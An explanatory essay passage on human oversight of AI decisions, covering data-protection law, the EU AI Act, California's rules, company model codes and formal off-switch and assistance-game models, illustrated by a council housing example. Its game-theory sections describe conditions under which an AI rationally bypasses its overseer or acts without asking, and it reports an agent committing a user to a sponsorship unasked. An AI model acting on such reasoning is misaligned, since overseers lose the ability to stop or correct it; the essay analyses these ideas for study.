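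Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for the body that represents London's boroughs, explains that human review has two roles in this system. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also one of the safeguards people are owed when a decision is solely automated. If an officer properly studies a file before the offer goes out, the decision stays outside Articles 22A to 22D. A review of the same file after a complaint helps the council comply with those articles.

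The second arrangement is common in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically but requires them to involve qualified staff when a user complains. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) examines what makes such an intervention legitimate, and whether a human's presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Part of the answer must depend on who complains, because a family that never learns that software ranked it has no reason to ask for a human review.

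*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies the test to recruitment. Human involvement is meaningful if people make the final decision on every candidate, including those with low scores. If the housing officer carefully read the ten highest-ranked files but never opened the rest, the software alone would have turned down all the other families.

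The ICO also says it is not enough that managers and psychologists helped to design the model that produces the scores. Data protection law differs here from the theory of tracking and tracing, under which the head of housing may control every allocation without opening a file. The law still treats the allocations as solely automated if nobody looks at the individual cases, because it protects an applicant's claim to have somebody consider their case, which good control from a distance does not satisfy.

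Many organisations seem not to know whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, and the finding is a regulator's judgement rather than a legal ruling.

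The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers the whole framework inadequate. In a report of 14 September 2026, it found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) quotes this sentence in *Human rights in the loop* and explains that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time they have.

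The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. It calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on very powerful ones that could cause widespread and very serious harm, including by evading effective human control. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. For now, the committee's recommendations are only advice.

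### What the EU AI Act gives the overseer

Some data protection rules do not apply when a human is involved in the decision. But the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even if a human makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, such as housing assistance, which the Act's preamble mentions.

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some measures go into the product itself, and the provider may leave others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Together, they must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

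- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions.
- Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available for this.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
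- Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In the housing office, the supplier would have to tell the officer that the software misreads some medical letters, show what a rank of three means, and provide a way to move a family up the list. These requirements mostly give the officer knowledge and power. The officer must also be made aware of automation bias, but can know about the tendency and still give in to it at file thirty-five. Article 14 also requires only that the overseer be *enabled* to do these things, so a supplier could comply fully and sell the software to a council where nobody ever overrides it.

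Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may just repeat it. But if legislators consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

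Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the two families would learn about the software even if the officer made the final decision.

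McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, an opinion piece on the news site The Next Web, that the human in the loop needs "a real job". Article 26 of the Act supports this reading, since assigning someone the role without training or authority would breach it. Article 26 does not specify how many files a competent person can review in a given time.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, is now 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms this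 date and notes that some high-risk rules will not apply until 2028. Until the duties apply, an applicant in the EU who objects to an automated decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### California's narrower definition

American lawmakers have not settled on one standard for human control. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of proposals, found bills that forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, bills that require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others that require "oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". The bills often leave unclear whether a human must make the initial decision or only hear an appeal.

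California defines human involvement in more detail than most states. Its privacy regulator's rules, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

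Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must notify people before using it, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases let people opt out. For some decisions, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

The regulator's earlier draft definition also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that serves as a key factor in it, but the final rules dropped this. They therefore differ considerably from SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice reasoned that a score can itself be the decision when a human lender relies on it heavily. California's rules don't cover a landlord whose employee properly analyses each score and file, even if the employee usually follows the score. Nor do they cover a public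 housing office, however it uses scores, because they apply only to businesses.

California gives the most usable test of a reviewer. The council could ask an officer to explain what a rank of three means, check which documents the officer opened, and look up whether the officer may change the list. The council would find it harder to tell whether the officer had analysed the documents or only scrolled through them.

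### Codes for the model

Companies that build AI models have written their own codes for how a model should treat the people in charge of it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version based on faithfulness to human intent. Under this version, instructions are normally the best evidence of what people want, but the model is supposed to serve what they value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Human agency is another of the code's five values.

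This leaves more to the model's judgement than strict obedience would. If the officer asks for a points scale that clears the backlog, a model that also considers the council's values might propose one that clears it more slowly but treats sick children better. The result could fit the council's deeper reasons better, but the model would also have a larger part in working out what those reasons are.

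Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to let a task fail rather than get around a rule, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). In September Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft, and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

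Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging work, escaping monitoring or preventing its own retraining or shutdown. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without knowing it, so people need to be able to find and fix the mistake.

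These codes cover a part of human control that Article 14 assumes. A stop button is useful only if the system does not work around it. But even if a model always accepts correction, the officer may not notice what needs correcting. The codes also describe only what the companies intend, so the models need to be tested to find out whether training has achieved it.

The table compares what these laws and codes require of the person and of the organisations around them.

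| Law or code | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | What someone must be able to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the EU guidelines | All the relevant data, and enough to judge them competently | Change the decision | The organisation must show that the involvement was real; if it was not, it must explain the logic |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified in the articles | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene afterwards on request | The organisation must show that it followed the rules |
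| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | The system's abilities and limits, the meaning of its output, and the danger of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | The provider documents the oversight measures; the deployer keeps logs |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information | Make or change the decision | The business must explain the logic and the outcome on request |
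| OpenAI's Model Spec | No duty on the person | Direct the model within OpenAI's limits | No duty on the person |
| Microsoft's draft code | No duty on the person | Shut the model down | No duty on the person |
| Anthropic's constitution | No duty on the person | Correct, retrain or shut down the model through legitimate channels | No duty on the person |

The laws put the burden of proof on organisations, which is sensible because an officer cannot produce the supplier's documents. But an organisation can meet most of the laws' requirements with job descriptions, training records and logs. None of the laws expressly requires it to measure how often its reviewers catch errors.

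### Whether people can do what the rules expect

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and some require the human input to be meaningful. Green objected that all three assume abilities that people have not reliably shown in experiments. Reviewers often fail to spot a bad recommendation, and when they override the algorithm, they may override a good one.

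Oversight policies can therefore do harm as well as fail. A council that might otherwise have rejected a flawed ranking system may buy it because an officer will be checking it, and then blame the officer when a family wrongly loses a flat.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for the decision at all, then produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could review and reject the proposal before the agency went ahead. This would be slow and expensive for small councils, and trial results may not hold once officers are tired or the software has changed. But untested oversight has the same limits, and without a trial they remain hidden.

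In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2024) accepted much of this diagnosis but sought a remedy in institutional design. Overseers may fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies face similar problems with officials and build distrust into their rules through, for instance, limited terms, collective decisions, duties to give reasons, and courts. Laux applied these principles to AI and distinguished people who oversee a system's daily operation from those who review the overseers' work. The council might rotate officers, have two of them decide disputed cases together, and ask an outside body to recheck a sample of files.

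This arrangement relies on the second group being more independent than the first, rather than on any one officer staying alert. A reviewer who reports to the manager who dislikes overrides will probably repeat the officer's mistakes. Article 14 concentrates on the relationship between the AI system and its designated human. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) criticises this focus on related grounds, arguing that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people who shape the system and those it affects. On this view, an officer who can ring the developer and who hears from tenants may oversee the system better than one with a clearer screen.

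In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) questioned whether humans in automated systems are always there to correct errors, and described the range of roles that lawmakers give them. A human may correct mistakes, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or bear responsibility. A human may also slow the process down, help people use the system, stand in for human values, or keep a job that a machine would otherwise take. These roles need different skills and working conditions, and rules that don't specify the role can leave one person with several incompatible ones.

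To correct errors, for example, the officer with forty files should concentrate on the few cases where the ranking is most likely to be wrong. Respecting the applicants' dignity requires giving every family a hearing, including those whose place on the list is obvious. Adding friction slows the work on each file, but the manager may have hired the officer to get through the list faster. A low rate of caught errors is damning if the officer's job is to correct the system, but less so if it is to hear people out.

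Crootof and colleagues also warned that a human and a machine together may combine the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths. Green's proposal would require the council to test for this before buying the software, by showing that its own officers, with forty files and one afternoon, catch the errors this system makes.

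## Formal models of deciding together

The council could use a trial of the kind Green proposes to measure how well its officers do with one system and one way of using it. To judge whether another arrangement would do better, the council needs an account of how the officer and the system produce a result together. Researchers have built mathematical models of this process. These models show only what follows if officers behave in a certain way, so their results depend heavily on the assumptions made about the person.

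### The person as an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, write down a question and receive an answer from an outside source, called the oracle. How the oracle arrives at its answers makes no difference to the theory. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as the oracle. The program is the part of the decision that developers could write in advance, and the person answers questions at the points where the developers could not, perhaps because the answer takes moral judgement or experience of life.

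Some questions make no difference, because the program ignores the answer or reaches the same result by another path. Chiodo and colleagues therefore look for real queries, points at which a person's answer changes which results the system can still reach. The person may also halt the program when it asks something, but a halt does not count as a result. This gives three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real queries. The person can stop it but cannot otherwise change what it produces.
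- In *endpoint action*, the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real query, and there may be no limit on the number.

Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination and gets one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the planner lists the fastest route, the most economical one and one that passes plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might type only that they want to visit their sibling. The planner asks when they want to travel, then what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may eventually suggest taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

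Suppose the planner asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether speed matters more than fuel. In theory, it could instead work out a route for every possible set of answers and let the driver choose from the list, which would turn the exchange into a single endpoint action. But each question doubles the number of combinations, so the list would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries. At one second each, the driver would need 12 days without a break to review them, whereas answering 20 questions takes a few minutes. Similarly, an officer working on the council's allocation policy can settle 20 points about illness, overcrowding and waiting time one by one, but could not pick the best of a million finished drafts.

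Real queries are hard to count because whether a question is one can depend on the program's other questions. Suppose a program must find the sum of two unknown whole numbers, and asks whether the first number is even and then whether the second is. The first answer rules out no totals, so the first question is not a real query. The second question is a real query, because the two answers together show whether the total is odd or even, but it would not be one if the program had skipped the first question. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole program, and may still miss answers that matter only in combination. The definition also counts trivial questions. If the officer chooses the font of the offer letter, the letter changes, so the question is a real query. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a program could ask people what 1 + 1 is, or reverse the answers they give.

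The definitions assume almost nothing about the person, who may be tired or mistaken, or may even toss a coin each morning to choose that day's moral values. But Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction because it has the most potential for safety and for fitting results to human values. That recommendation depends on the person, because each answer has to contribute judgement that the program lacks. An officer who clicks "yes" forty times without reading takes part in an involved interaction with the same number of real queries as a careful officer. Asking more questions may even make things worse, since it tires people and gives their biases more chances to affect the result.

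A single real query can also fail if the person has no good way to answer it. In April 2019, the fire alarm system at Notre-Dame cathedral reported a fire but not its exact location, and staff had to check before calling the fire brigade. A guard climbed to the attic of the building next door, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called.

Other researchers make stronger assumptions about the oracle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that argue with each other in front of a judge, models human judgement as an oracle whose answers vary randomly and independently, even when the program repeats a question. A program could then reduce errors by asking several times and taking the majority answer. Repeating the question would not help with an officer who misreads the same kind of medical letter every time.

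### Explaining a result and answering for it

To ask a person a real question, the system has to put some of its unfinished work into terms that person can understand. Its questions therefore leave a record and break one large black box into several smaller ones. The overcrowded family could learn, for instance, that the system asked whether damp was making the other family's child ill, and that the officer said yes.

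But a longer chain of questions and answers makes it harder to say whose contribution caused the result. In an endpoint action, the officer chose from a shortlist. In a chain of thirty exchanges, a different fifth answer would have led to different later questions, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered them. Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off in which arrangements that reveal more about how a result came about make it harder to assign responsibility for that result.

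The argument for the trade-off is informal rather than a proof, and the trade-off mainly concerns causes. The head of housing can satisfy the tracing condition without knowing which answer decided the outcome.

A court awarding damages faces a harder problem. Chiodo and colleagues look for a solution in British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly disease caused by asbestos. Workers exposed to asbestos at several jobs could not show which employer's fibres had made them ill, so the courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long the worker had spent there. Parliament later let victims recover the full amount from one employer, which could then claim a share from the others. On the same principle, if a family wrongly loses a flat, a supplier that ignored a known fault and a council that allowed ninety seconds per file might both have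 to pay, and the officer would not take all the blame.

### Combining two sources of evidence

Real queries give a person influence, which may make the result better or worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study when an AI's advice improves decisions that depend on an uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. In their model, the person combines their own evidence with evidence from the AI. For common measures of error, they prove that the benefit of the advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using the advice badly, so the person does worse than they would have alone if the penalty is larger.

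New information can be very valuable. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases but wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Someone who sees only one flag should put the chance of disease at 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

Now suppose the doctor and the AI rely on the same X-ray and always agree. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence will believe it is 83%. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

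The harm from neglecting the correlation depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the system bases an estimate on ten items and the officer has already considered six of them, the overlap is 0.6. For people who combine evidence correctly, overlap makes the AI less useful but never harmful. For people who neglect the correlation, the AI always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, because they learn little from it and double-count the evidence they already had.

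The table shows three cases, calculated from the formulas of Amin and colleagues. In each case, the person neglects the correlation, and their own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge that they and the AI both start with. The numbers compare the precision of the AI's evidence with the precision of the person's. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, which is the average squared error.

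| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.67, an AI half as precise as the person does harm, an equally precise one helps, and one 1.2 times as precise does better without the person. Improving the AI does not remove the overlap. If it gathers more evidence from the same sources, new and familiar items increase at about the same rate. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

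An invented example, which does not come from their paper, shows the double counting at work. The officer and the system each estimate how many weeks of school the child will miss if the family stays in the damp home. The officer's errors have a variance of 1 and the system's have a variance of 0.5. If the errors were independent, the best weights would be 1/3 for the officer's estimate and 2/3 for the system's, so the officer uses those. The variance of the combined estimate is then

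(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 0.5 + 2 × (1/3) × (2/3) × √0.5 × r = 0.333 + 0.314r

where r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. The combined estimate beats the AI alone only while r is below about 0.53. Above that, the officer would do better to copy the system's number. They might never find this out, because they would still be far more accurate than they were without the system.

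The officer's evidence still has some value at that point. An officer who knew the correlation would give their own estimate a weight of 1/6 and reach a variance of 0.479, slightly lower than the system's 0.5. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually do best. But in their model this happens only because of correlation neglect, since a person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI. So the council could replace the officer, or show the officer which of the system's evidence is new.

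Real people may make a different mistake, giving an AI's evidence too little weight. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of the model on data from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's response. They found that people did not completely neglect the correlation, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People were right 85.1% of the time with help from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time.

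Distrust of this kind reduces accuracy when the AI is strong but protects people when it is weak. According to the extended model, a weak AI can harm people who neglect the correlation and trust it fully once the overlap passes 50%. At the level of trust in the experiment, the overlap would have to pass 86% for this to happen. Training officers to trust the system more could therefore backfire if it mostly repeats what is in the file.

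All this assumes that the question has a factual answer, which is true of how much school the child will miss but not of how many points illness should earn.

### A goal that only the person knows

Assistance games model how a robot learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and updates its estimate of the right one by watching what the person does. Both do better when the robot learns the goal, so the person has a reason to teach the robot.

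In one of their examples, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a general preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own work, but the robot can infer that they care about both almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

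To draw this inference, the robot has to know what the person would have done with other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as distinctive of assistance games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the person and robot play repeatedly. With these algorithms, the pair earns on average, in the long run, at least 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned.

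*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to examine when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. The AI is considering one action, which it can take at once or propose to the person, who then allows it or presses the off switch. The AI can also switch itself off. It aims to benefit the person but is uncertain whether the action would.

In an invented case, an AI's proposed action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person, and switching the AI off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the AI defers to the person, who knows the action's true value, the person allows it only if it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting at once, so the AI has no reason to disable its off switch. They also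 prove that deferring to such a person is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result depends on the person knowing what they want and choosing accordingly. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 5(1 − e) − 4e, or 5 − 9e. Deferring stops being the better option when this value falls to 1, at an error rate of 4/9, or about 44%. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so the person needs to be only slightly better than chance.

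The more confident an AI is, the more accurate its overseer must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the chance of +10 is 90%, acting at once is worth 8.2 and deferring is worth 9 − 9.8e, so deferring is better only if the error rate is below about 8%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a confident housing system should bypass a mediocre officer. In the model, only the officer's accuracy matters, not their authority. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude should not resist legitimate correction even when it disagrees.

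Designers could give the AI more reason to defer by making it less certain about what people want, but an AI that is too uncertain is of little use. In the model, the person's choice is also the AI's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the AI might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### When the AI has information of its own

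In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI may do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether it has legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

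| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing whether the AI has legacy or modern code. They refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the overall average is 1. If the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

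If the AI could tell the person which code it had, they would approve only code that matched their version, which would raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when an AI can pass on everything it has observed, nothing is lost by leaving every decision to a rational person. But giving the person only a little more information can sometimes make it optimal for the AI to defer less.

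A warning is also useless if the person does not recognise it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to give way. Its supervisor cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She gains 430 from a safe retrieval and loses 840 from a hazardous one, so she expects to gain 49 on average and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty and would change nothing, so the robot carries out the dangerous retrieval without asking. If both understood that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard, the question would serve as a warning and she would stop the retrieval.

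This is a reason not to have the housing system ask the officer to confirm every offer. The officer would answer more questions but learn less from being asked. A system that asked only about doubtful medical letters would give the officer a reason to open the file, provided it could identify those letters.

In each of these games, the person's goal exists before the AI gets involved and does not change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the original model also assumes a single numerical scale of value, and parity between options is one reason to doubt that people have such a scale. The officer drafting the allocation policy does not fit the assumption of a fixed goal. They had no view on "medical urgency" at first and came to like the rule after the system proposed it. An assistance game can treat this only as the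 system discovering what the officer wanted all along, so it cannot distinguish an AI that found the officer's goal from one that supplied it.

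## What makes a decision a person's own when AI helped

When an officer adopts a rule that software suggested, the decision can still be the officer's own. People get most of their ideas from elsewhere, and an officer who first heard of "medical urgency" from a colleague could still make the rule their own. Harry Frankfurt, Richard Moran and Joseph Raz each gave an influential account of what this takes, though none was writing about AI.

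### Endorsing, deciding and having options

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in the structure of their will. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he grants that other species have desires and that some even seem to deliberate. But people also form "second-order desires", or desires about their own desires. Two addicts may both crave a drug and take it, but only the one who is glad to have the craving has made it their own. The other hates the craving and wants not to act on it.

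On this view, the person must wholeheartedly want this particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, so mild approval of it is not enough. The officer may want to house people by need and also want to finish the policy by Friday. If they adopt the points scale because it is ready, but wish they cared less about the deadline, they are like the unwilling addict.

*The Intercepted Self* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to AI assistants that might use data about people's past behaviour to draw up plans for them. It raises the concern that people may identify less with decisions they reach this way. Moran's work helps explain why they might, even if the data are accurate.

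In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. "What was I about to do?" is a theoretical question, which a person answers by discovering an intention they already had. "What am I going to do now?" is a deliberative question, which a person answers by deciding. Someone making up their mind considers the reasons for and against an option rather than facts about themselves.

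Suppose the AI has studied 300 of the officer's old decisions and reports that the officer gives illness twice as much weight as waiting time. Even if this is true, if the officer copies the figure into the policy because it is evidently what they think, they have described their habits without deciding how much illness ought to count. The report could still be useful as a warning. Moran accepts that people sometimes need to look at themselves from outside, like a gambler who has resolved to stop and has to be realistic about whether they will keep to it.

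In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". This requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear but has no choice that matters. Similarly, an officer who may change only the font of the offer letter is not an author of housing policy.

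Philosophers disagree about what makes a range of options adequate. Raz thought that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of what is good, so removing a bad option takes away nothing of value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong, and Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may need access to immoral options for their range to be adequate. If so, a system that silently removed every unfair scale might take away part of the officer's choice.

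### Sharing an aim with a machine

Frankfurt, Moran and Raz mostly consider one person's will, but the officer and the AI drafted the policy together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out conditions that are enough for two people to share an intention, such as travelling together to Boston:

- Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
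- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another on the way.
- Each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The travellers do not need to have the same reasons for going, or to owe each other anything. Gilbert (2022) disagrees with the second claim in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*. She argues that if Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops halfway, Marta has the standing, which a bystander lacks, to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he does not. José also needs Marta's agreement to drop out without fault, so he cannot simply announce that he is going home.

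Gilbert explains this through joint commitment. People who act together have openly expressed their readiness to commit to a goal "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, like a single person who endorses it. Because they make the commitment together, each can hold the others to it. Bratman replies that obligations are common in shared activity but not part of its basic structure. For example, the members of a string quartet might all admire Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet still play together.

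An AI system can do much of what Bratman describes. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that these agents adjust to feedback, break a person's goal into steps and keep track of it over a long exchange. But Yao denies that they form intentions to act together or have genuine common knowledge with the user, and calls the result a "functional illusion" of cooperation. Failing to meet Bratman's conditions would not prove that the cooperation is an illusion, because he offers them as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary.

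The illusion can be expensive whichever theory of machine intentions is right. Yao cites a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's terms, Heyneman controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how", and their plans did not mesh because he never saw the agent agree to the sponsorship. Yao would require agents to ask for confirmation before making any such commitment. Courts would then read the agent's log to find out whether a harmful step was a means to the user's aim or served a new aim that the user had never been asked about.

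In the housing office, the gap between the officer and the system is more likely to be in what a word means. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that writing down a goal does not ensure that everyone interprets it the same way or that it stays up to date. The officer may take "medical urgency" to mean that a child will get worse in the damp, while the system measures it by hospital admissions.

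Gilbert's idea of joint commitment fits an AI much less well. If the officer abandons the fourth draft, the software has no standing to rebuke them, and a rule that people need a machine's agreement before dropping a project would undermine human control. Gilbert does allow for an understanding that one party may leave at will. Even so, the officer's obligations are to the council and the applicants. The officer and the software can therefore share a goal without owing each other anything.

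### The person as responsible supervisor

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that people and machines can collaborate without being equals. A self-driving car pursues a goal while following traffic rules, and it defers to people who can stop or update it. Nyholm compares the car to a small child raking leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task, watches, and would step in if it went badly. If an adult took a child along to rob a bank and the child held the gun, the adult would still be the one to blame.

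The car and the small child lack what Nyholm calls responsible agency, the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and either defend it or change it. Responsibility therefore falls on the people who start, supervise and manage the collaboration, though it may be hard to say who they are. A passenger chooses the destination, but the manufacturer may monitor the car and update its software. Nyholm would ask who can start or stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. He accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people completely lost control of a machine.

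It may be simpler to drop the talk of collaboration and say that people are responsible for how they use their tools. The officer would be responsible either way. A bigger difficulty is that a human sets the goal in all of Nyholm's examples. The car's owner decides to get groceries, whereas the housing system proposed part of the policy's goal.

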